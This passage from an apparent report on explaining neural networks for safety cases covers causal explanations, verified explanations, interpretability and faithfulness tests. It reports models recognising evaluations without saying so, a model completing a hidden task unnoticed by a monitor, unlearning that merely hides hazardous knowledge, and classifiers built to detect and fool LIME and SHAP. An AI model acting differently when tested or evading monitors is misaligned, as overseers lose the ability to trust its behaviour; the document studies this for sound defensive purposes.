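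### From a cause to an explanation

In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define an explanation in terms of what a person knows. An explanation is something the person isn't certain of but that, if true, would be an actual cause of the output, whatever the truth about anything else they are unsure of. If an investigator knows that the detector fired but not what was in the image, "a head was visible" is an explanation. It is not an explanation for a colleague who has already seen the head.

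Chockler and Halpern apply a later version of this idea to images. Their definition is relative to a set of images that someone considers possible. Some features explain an output if:

- giving the features these values produces the output in every image in the set
- whenever an image has these values and the output, at least one of the features is part of an actual cause
- no smaller selection of the features would do
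- at least one image in the set has both these values and the output.

Under this definition, the same output can have several explanations. The head alone explains why the detector fired, and so do the legs alone. Similarly, a classifier might recognise a cat by its ears and nose, or by its tail and hind paws. Under an earlier, simplified definition by other researchers, only all of these parts together would count as an explanation. Few features guarantee an output in every possible image, so Chockler and Halpern also allow partial explanations, which meet the conditions only with a certain probability.

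Outputs that report an absence are harder to explain. Brain tumours are rare, so a classifier that checks scans from the general population will almost always output "no tumor". A single pixel can then score well as a partial explanation, because most scans with that pixel value get the same output. Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities only over patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring probabilities very close to 1. An explanation would then have to cover all the likely tumour sites. If doctors know how small a tumour can be, the explanation could consist of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

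When Chockler and Halpern wrote, no tool for explaining image classifiers could explain why a classifier reported that something was absent. The tools ranked pixels by importance, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so every pixel matters equally to a finding of no tumour. This is a serious gap for a system like SMIRK, whose most severe hazard comes from reporting an empty road when someone is there.

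### Finding the pixels that are enough

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a tool based on these ideas. In its causal model, each pixel is either visible or masked, and the output is 1 if the classifier still gives the original label. An explanation is a smallest set of pixels that is enough for that label when all other pixels are masked, so masking any pixel in the set as well would change the label.

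The model assumes that pixels don't cause one another. Chockler and Halpern had written that pixels may well be causally connected and that explanation tools should account for this. Chockler and colleagues reply that the connections are in the world, not in the data the classifier receives. Covering a dog's head with a black patch doesn't change the pixels that show its tail. This is a fair defence if the question is what caused the classifier's output. The same distinction between data and the world separates the ventilator record from the patient.

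Finding an exact explanation is impractical. Even checking whether a given set of pixels qualifies is co-NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. ReX therefore approximates:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and tests which combinations of them keep the label.
2. It scores each rectangle by how few others it needs. A rectangle that is enough alone scores 1, and two that are needed together score 1/2 each.
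3. It divides the promising rectangles again and repeats the process until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
4. It does all this 20 times with different random divisions and averages the scores.
5. It starts with a fully masked image and reveals the pixels in order of their scores until the label returns.

The result is always enough for the label, but it may contain some unnecessary pixels. Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools by applying the last step to every tool's ranking. These are the average sizes of the explanations on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as a share of the image:

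| Classifier | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 66.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 43.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 54.8% |

Grad-CAM makes a heat map from activity inside the network, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP. ReX gave the smallest explanations for all three classifiers, though it is designed to produce small ones. Its explanations for the ViT were about five times as large as those for ResNet50, which may be due more to the classifiers than to ReX.

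Other results are less clear. In one test, Chockler and colleagues covered part of each photograph with a black patch that didn't change the label. With ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch. But KernelSHAP scored 92% with explanations that covered two-thirds of the image, so the patches must have been fairly small and a high score fairly easy to get. On one dataset, ReX's explanations overlapped well with human outlines of the main object, but on another, Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better. However, a classifier may be using the background, in which case a good explanation should fall outside the outline.

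ReX can find more than one explanation for an image. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. A picture of a starfish had four separate explanations. Hiding any one of them would probably leave the label unchanged, just as hiding the head doesn't stop the two-cue detector. Several separate explanations are a sign that the classifier can recognise a partly hidden object.

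The number of times ReX runs the classifier grows in proportion to the number of pixels. An explanation took about six seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so explaining one second of video at 30 frames a second would take about three minutes. That is fast enough for an investigation but not for use in a moving car. Chockler and colleagues plan to develop near-real-time versions of ReX for object detectors.

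ReX has two further limitations as evidence in a safety case. First, if a fully masked image already gets the label, the explanation is an empty set. A detector that reports "no pedestrian" for a fully masked image would therefore get an empty explanation whenever it missed someone. Second, the chosen pixels are enough to produce the label only with the mask that ReX used, and might get a different label against another background.

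### Explanations with proofs

Some researchers use solvers to prove that a set of features is sufficient across a range of inputs. A solver calculates bounds on the network's outputs for the entire range at once. If the lowest possible score for the current class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no input in the range can change the classification.

*VeriX* (2023) uses a solver to look for a small set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees the classification even when the other pixels vary by up to a chosen amount, ε. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) object that VeriX treats all errors alike. Mistaking a stop sign for a no-passing sign is much less dangerous than mistaking it for a 60 km/h sign, but whichever error requires the smallest change to the image may dominate the analysis.

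Their own method, ViTaX, lets the user choose the dangerous alternative. It ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score for that class, then searches for the longest list from the top of the ranking that passes this test:

lowest possible score for "stop" > highest possible score for "60 km/h"

The solver calculates both scores while each listed pixel varies by up to ε in any direction and the others stay fixed. Adding a pixel can only widen the range of possible outputs, so once a list fails, every longer one fails too. ViTaX can therefore use binary search, which takes about ten solver runs for a 784-pixel image, whereas VeriX needs about one run per pixel.

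The guarantee covers only one image, one alternative class and changes to the listed pixels. A new photograph of the same sign would differ slightly in almost every pixel, so the proof would not apply to it unless the list included the whole image. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues left out an optional condition on the remaining classes, so the model could still predict a third class. They offer no automatic way to choose ε, a limit on pixel values that doesn't correspond directly to rain or glare.

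VeriX fixes the pixels in its explanation and varies the rest, so its explanation is a sufficient set. ViTaX instead varies the pixels in its explanation and fixes the rest, so its proof does not show that those pixels are sufficient. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by keeping ViTaX's pixels and replacing the others with pixels from images of the dangerous class. The classifier avoided the dangerous class in 97% of trials with handwritten digits, but in only 70% with traffic signs.

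In the main comparison, on traffic signs, ViTaX's explanations averaged 31 features and took 47 seconds, while VeriX's averaged 765 and took about 26 minutes. Wang and colleagues present the shorter explanations as more focused, but a short list also means that the guarantee failed after only a few features. They acknowledge that a robust classifier would produce a long list. A longer list is better for a safety argument, but an empty list may be the most useful result, because it indicates that a small change to a single sensitive pixel might be enough to cause the dangerous error.

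The largest network they tested ViTaX on classified small images of handwritten digits and had 693,802 parameters, compared with about 25 million in ResNet50. Each explanation took about a minute. For this and the other complex networks, they switched to a solver called CP-Star, for which they cite a paper on probabilistic robustness, so the guarantees for these networks appear to hold with high probability, not with certainty. Their proof that ViTaX's explanations are correct assumes a solver that never makes a mistake. They describe Exact Star as such a solver, but it took about 31 seconds per image on a small digit classifier, and they consider it often infeasible for very large networks.

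## Can the causes be found inside a neural network?

Masking pixels or altering a sensor reading shows how a network's output depends on its input. To find out how the network computes that output, engineers have to examine its internal steps. A network consists of layers of small computing units, or neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, which later layers use. Software can read and overwrite every activation, so engineers can intervene inside the network as well as on its input. The field that does this, mechanistic interpretability, aims to describe a network's computation in terms people can understand.

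### Removing and replacing activations

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a neuron's influence, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. If a detector then misses people but still finds cars, the neuron probably helps it find people.

If removing a neuron changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Two neurons may carry the same signal, so removing only one has no effect, just as hiding the head or the legs alone did not stop the two-cue detector. A large effect can also mislead, because the neuron's activation may never be zero in normal use, and later layers may respond unpredictably when it is.

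Activation patching instead replaces an activation with one from another input. Engineers might run the detector on a photograph of an empty road, then on the same photograph with a man in it. They then rerun the detector on the empty road, but copy in one neuron's activation from the run with the man. If the detector now reports a person, that neuron carries enough information to change the result. Patching locates the information but doesn't show what later layers do with it.

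Causal abstraction goes further by testing a hypothesis about the whole computation. Engineers write down a simple causal model with a few variables and assign each variable to a neuron or group of neurons. The hypothesis is correct if changing a variable in the simple model always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes activation patching, circuit analysis, steering and several other methods within this framework. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) identifies the framework's core method as the interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction made in advance.

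### An interchange intervention, step by step

Suppose a very small network decides whether a car should brake. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: h is 1 if a head is visible, l is 1 if legs are visible, and r is 1 if something is in the road. Inside are three neurons:

- a = h + l
- b = max(0, h + l − 1)
- c = r

The output is max(0, a − b + c − 1), and the car brakes if this is above 0.

An engineer suspects that the network works in two stages. First it computes P, which is 1 if a head or legs are visible. Then it brakes if P and r are both 1. The engineer's hypothesis is that neurons a and b together carry P, which equals a − b. One test of it goes like this:

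1. Run the network on a traffic cone in the road (h = 0, l = 0, r = 1). The car doesn't brake.
2. Run it on a person standing on the pavement, with nothing in the road (h = 1, l = 1, r = 0). The car doesn't brake.
3. Work out what the simple model predicts if P comes from the person and r from the cone. Both are 1, so the car should brake.
4. Run the network on the cone again, but overwrite a and b with their values from the person.

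| Run | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone in the road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person on the pavement | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cone, with a and b from the person | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car brakes, as predicted. It doesn't brake in either original scene, so the engineer can't have caused the braking just by copying an output from one run to the other.

The eight possible inputs give 64 pairs of scenes, and the hypothesis predicts the result correctly for all of them. A few successful swaps would be weak evidence, because a wrong hypothesis can pass them. If the engineer had assigned P to neuron a alone, the cone test would still have succeeded, with an output of 2, but that hypothesis fails for ten of the 64 pairs. For example, copying only a from the person into an empty scene makes the car brake even though nothing is there.

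Large networks rarely match a simple model this exactly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers who study these networks in practice look for an approximate match.

### What a match would add to a safety argument

Test results support claims about inputs like those tested, but evidence about the network's mechanism could support claims about other inputs too. Suppose engineers show that a real detector recognises people in one part of the network, locates objects in another, and combines the results in a fixed way. They could then argue that it will respond correctly to a person in a position that never occurred in the tests, as long as each part works correctly.

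The argument would still depend on tests of how well the first part recognises people. It would also assume that the network works the same way on unfamiliar inputs. The swaps provide little evidence of that because they use the same images as the tests. A thousand images provide 999,000 ordered pairs, but an engineer can't use that number as n in the 3/n rule, because the pairs all reuse the same thousand images.

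If the simple model is right for 99% of swaps, it may be an excellent scientific description of the network. But the remaining 1% is a hundred times larger than a permitted failure rate of one in 10,000, and it could include all the dangerous cases.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

A claim about the mechanism also assumes that engineers have found the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They used networks that compute simple true-or-false functions and are small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

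Researchers can start by isolating a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. Here too, several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

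This can easily happen when a network has duplicate signals. If two neurons both indicate that a person is present, and later layers respond to either, a circuit containing just one of them, whichever it is, reproduces the behaviour. An engineer who finds only one may expect the detector to fail whenever that neuron does, although the other would take over.

In such small networks, this ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the output, because researchers can check every possible input. They can't check every image a camera might produce. Two explanations of a pedestrian detector could give the same predictions for every test image but different ones for the first foggy image, so a safety case that relies on only one of them may be wrong about fog. Engineers can look for images on which the two explanations give different predictions, then run the network on those images to rule out explanations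 that predict the wrong output. If all the remaining explanations predict safe behaviour throughout the operating domain, it matters less which one is true.

Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework in which an explanation must pass several complementary tests. These tests should eliminate some candidate explanations, but more than one may remain.

### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction needs a rule for translating activations into the variables of the simple model. In the braking example, the rule is the subtraction P = a − b, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the rule to be simple.

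In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if any rule is allowed, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Roughly, this is because activations often retain enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated rule can work out the input and then calculate whatever value the simple model needs. The match is perfect, but it reveals nothing about the network because the rule has done the computing.

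Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear rules, which are weighted sums of activations. They justify the restriction with the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly. A linear rule will miss anything important that a network encodes in another way. More complicated rules might find it, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. They conclude that causal abstraction must be combined with assumptions about how networks encode information, and they want researchers to study those assumptions.

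In a safety case, the assumption about encoding should therefore be a separate claim with its own evidence. As a control, engineers could also repeat the search on a network with random weights, or with an algorithm they know to be wrong. If the match is about as good, the original result provides very little evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

### Can people read single neurons?

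The problem would be much easier if individual neurons had clear meanings, because engineers could assign a variable directly to a neuron instead of searching for a rule. For several years, most researchers thought this was unrealistic. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude language models, wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

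A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate models that re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features, each with a clearer meaning. An assessor who relies on these features has to trust the autoencoder as well as the original network.

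In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation about as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader case for this approach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these units had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and he could not yet explain 2–4%. In a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons had counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

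Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Someone who already suspects that a neuron is about the Titanic may easily find a link to steam engines. A stricter test is to write the description first and use it to predict when the neuron will fire. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), applies this test to another language model. Given only the description, a second model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

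That is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires on one passage in a hundred and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time, whether or not it fires, about five in six predicted firings would be false alarms.

Tigges and colleagues also ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that engineers could focus on a small share of the activity at any moment. But 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and the errors could be concentrated in a few unusual inputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

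The amount to read still grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token (a word or part of a word) to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases.

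Individual facts are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer. Most of these neurons represented ideas related to the fact, so a person can still understand them, but ablating them one at a time would make each seem unimportant.

Other researchers doubt that this amounts to understanding. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. That may be consistent with the 90% figure, because someone can know what most parts of a machine respond to without knowing how they work together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody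 outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to models with unpublished designs, though at least some probably do.

### A readable image classifier

Cammarata's result is for InceptionV1, a classifier that is closer to a car's perception system. When he and his colleagues first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After some changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly interpretable. The smaller versions had less specific neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

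Cammarata attributes the earlier confusion to weak tools and flaws in the architecture. According to *Media Monitor*, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

A developer may be able to make a perception network easier to read by choosing a suitable architecture at the start. In a pedestrian detector built this way, an engineer might trace which neurons feed the "person" output and find that one of them responds to zebra crossings. Ablating that neuron on images with and without crossings would then show how much the detector relies on it.

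However, a neuron that responds to zebra crossings is readable but unsafe to rely on for detecting pedestrians, so the share of readable neurons doesn't indicate how many are safe to rely on. Someone still has to recognise the problem, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. InceptionV1 also classifies whole photographs, whereas a detector in a car has to locate people at a distance many times a second, so a finding about InceptionV1's readability can't replace a measured error rate for the detector.

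### Finding specific faults in language models

Developers of large language models have gone further in using internal evidence to assess safety. These models can write code and operate computers with little supervision, and their developers worry that a model might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Internal analysis could help because it doesn't rely only on the model's visible behaviour.

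In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Although such models do worse on questions about the subject, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it from the network. This matters for a safety case because somebody might recover the hidden knowledge. Neurons also helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

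Anthropic introduced another tool in *Natural language autoencoders* in May 2026. One copy of a language model learns to turn an activation into a short text, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that text. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the text preserved more of the activation's information. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages for no obvious reason, and these texts helped researchers find the training data responsible.

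Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that a model was treating its input as a test. According to the blog post *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), these signs appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in under 1% of real conversations. The model did not mention being tested in its written reasoning. An assessor who read only that reasoning would have had no warning that the test results might not represent normal use.

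These texts can still be wrong. According to the technical paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness to the model's computation. A text might contain enough clues to reconstruct the activation and still mislead a human reader. For the language fault, researchers could check the hint against the training data, but a text that appears to describe a hidden intention is much harder to check.

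### How much of the safety conclusion rests on internal evidence?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a small number of customers in April. The main concern is that the model might do something inside Anthropic that leads to serious harm later, such as sabotaging safety research. The assessment mainly examines whether the model would attempt such an action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security.

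Internal evidence contributes mainly to the first part. A model that can recognise tests might pass them and still behave badly in service. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how Anthropic looked in the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic then suppressed those signs, which is a but-for test applied inside the model, and found no increase in the behaviour relevant to its main risks.

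The result is evidence against the worry that the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the tests. That evidence is weaker if the intervention suppressed only some of the recognition. If the model also encodes the same information elsewhere, the intervention could leave that copy intact, for the same reason that ablating one of two duplicate neurons has no effect.

Anthropic gave this experiment less prominence than records of how employees had used the model for real work, which doesn't look like a test. It also argued that the model was bad at keeping secrets. In one evaluation, the model had to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote out long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic described its other internal analysis of recent models as "limited", though reassuring.

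A table in the assessment lists six ways the model could cause harm and the reasons for thinking each unlikely. One reason is that the model probably lacks the tendency to attempt harm. Anthropic rates this reason as moderate in five cases and weak in the sixth. Internal analysis is part of the evidence for it and is not listed separately. Overall, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low, but was only moderately confident that the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies.

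Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a more formal argument with eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be able to secretly evade Anthropic's oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outline by an outside reader, identifies this claim as the most important. If it is false, the absence of observed misbehaviour is much weaker evidence for several of the other claims.

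The outline does not list any internal analysis as support for these claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that evidence from natural language autoencoders offers some reassurance about the first claim, but that most of the evidence comes from tests of what the models can do.

Anthropic's report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, calls a computation inside the model misaligned if a person who fully understood it would find it unethical or otherwise objectionable. It adds that such understanding might require interpretability tools "that may not currently exist". Anthropic is therefore making claims about internal computations but supporting them mostly with evidence about behaviour. That can be reasonable, as it is for a braking system with a measurable error rate, but it works less well when the worry is that behaviour in tests might be misleading.

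*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment of the argument by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

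Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or on evidence that training had given the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An argument from limited ability does not require understanding a model's internal workings, but it becomes weaker with each more capable model.

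## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful indirectly, by changing the input, the network or the training data and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. They can't mark it right or wrong directly because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a network's outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, identified 41 measures of explanation quality and found that few have a clear threshold for a good explanation. An assessor who receives a high score therefore still has to find out what faults the test could have revealed.

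### Deleting the highest-ranked features

One widely used test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest. If they really matter, the model's score for its original answer should fall sharply. A companion test keeps only those features, and the score should then hardly fall. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, researchers call the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If s is the score, x the input and R the set of features that the explanation picks out, then:

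comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency figure.

These tests can favour opposite explanations. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if it finds either a head and shoulders or a pair of legs, and 0 otherwise, and the image shows both.

| Explanation | Fall in score when these parts are deleted | Fall in score when only these parts remain |
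|---|---|---|
| Head and shoulders | 0 | 0 |
| Head and left leg | 1 | 1 |

Deletion favours the head and left leg, because removing them breaks up both pairs, but keeping only the listed parts favours the head and shoulders, which are enough for a detection. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that these two measures and a third can each reverse the others' rankings. They argue that developers have to justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose. Engineers should keep only the head and shoulders to support a claim that seeing those parts is enough, and delete the zebra crossing to support a claim that the detector doesn't depend on it.

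In practice, the measures also rank explanation methods differently. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, compared the rankings produced by several faithfulness measures. Some rankings were moderately correlated, but those from two measures showed no correlation with any of the others.

Another weakness of deletion is that it produces unnatural images. If a detector misses a man whose head is covered by a grey box, the cause may be the box itself rather than the loss of the head. Researchers can retrain the model on images with those features deleted, but they are then testing a different model.

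Engineers can also test an explanation by altering features inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features with the effects of altering them. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) and had no significant correlation with their direction. In this experiment, SHAP gave a rough idea of which features mattered, but not of whether they raised or lowered the output.

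### Randomising the network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should look very different from those of a trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, and compared the maps at each stage. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

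Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel, passed both checks. Two other popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained network. Integrated gradients, another feature attribution method, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

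These results are a reason not to judge maps by eye. An edge filter would also outline a pedestrian, so a map that does so is not good evidence that the detector responds to people.

If a method fails these checks on a network, an assessor has good reason to ignore its maps of that network. A pass shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the images and the task. On tasks designed so that one object in the picture determined the label and another was irrelevant, Guided Backprop passed too. Developers should therefore run the checks on their own network and data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the checks to detectors, the kind of network SMIRK uses.

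### Planting a false cue

Researchers can better judge whether an explanation is faithful by training a network to rely on a cue they have chosen. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the youngest patients in a dataset and trained a network to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to other patients' X-rays. They counted a network as reliant on the tag if this changed its answer to the youngest group more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They repeated the experiment with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

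When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, maps of networks that relied on the tag highlighted it, but maps of normal networks often did too. They scored each map by its similarity to an ideal one showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, four attribution methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

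They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who saw only predictions, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a false cue was 4. Explanations lowered it to 3, which is neither a recommendation nor a rejection. It reached 2 only when people had been warned about possible false cues and also saw results from TCAV, which tests for chosen concepts. TCAV can reveal a false cue only if someone has already thought to test for the right concept.

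*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different way of measuring how well explanations detect unknown cues, and concludes that some methods may work. But a recent experiment makes the problem of false alarms look worse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs:

- **Misleading:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark.
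- **Balanced:** half of each had the watermark.
- **Clean:** none had it.

Networks trained on the misleading version learned to use the watermark, as their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while what the network had learned explained at most 3%.

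Clark and colleagues therefore question some of the field's best-known successes, including a 2019 study in which a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. That network may well have relied on the watermark, but a similar map might have appeared even if it hadn't.

Maps can also miss a cue because it isn't in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't show why, because those images had no patch to highlight. The researchers found the cause by tracing the errors back to the training images. A pedestrian detector that learned to rely on crossings could likewise miss people where there isn't one.

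Some newer methods look for patterns across a whole dataset. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps from many images to reveal the different strategies a network uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares several models' rankings with statistical tests. Looking across a dataset is better than picking out a few striking maps, but if the maps mostly follow edges in the images, averaging thousands of them won't correct that bias.

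### Stable explanations and second opinions

If a network processes two almost identical photographs in almost the same way, the explanations for them should be similar. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which tiny changes to an image altered its saliency map but not its classification. In some, researchers could produce almost any map they wanted with changes too small for people to see.

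An unstable explanation is a poor basis for a safety claim, but a stable one may still be wrong. For example, Guided Backprop's maps stay much the same even when the network's weights are replaced with random values. And if small changes in the input sharply change the network's output, a faithful explanation should change sharply too.

Comparing methods has a similar limit. Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, as SHAP does when it conditions on features instead of intervening on them. Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. All five methods in the watermark experiment agreed, and an assessor who treated their results as independent evidence would have been badly misled.

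### Classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP

A developer who needs approval for a model also has a motive to make its explanations look good. Slack and colleagues showed how this could work. LIME and SHAP probe a model with altered copies of an input, and many of these copies don't look like real cases. A second classifier can therefore learn to recognise them. The researchers combined it with two others:

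e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) if it doesn't

One system sends real inputs to f, a classifier that decides entirely by race, and altered inputs to ψ, a classifier that uses only an irrelevant feature. In service, the inputs are real, so race decides the outcome. During an explanation, most of the inputs are altered copies, so the explanation largely describes ψ. Some diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected the test and reduced pollution only while it was running.

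On records of 6,172 criminal defendants, the trick moved the top ranking from race to the irrelevant feature in 100% of test cases for LIME and 84% for SHAP. The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the racist classifier in every test case, and the version built to fool SHAP did so in 91%. When ψ used two irrelevant features, SHAP was harder to fool, and race lost the top ranking in only 67% of cases.

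Changing LIME's settings did not expose classifiers built to fool it, but those classifiers did not fool SHAP. An assessor should therefore choose the explanation method after the developer has handed over the model. Researchers have also proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these problems would remain even if the methods were implemented well. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

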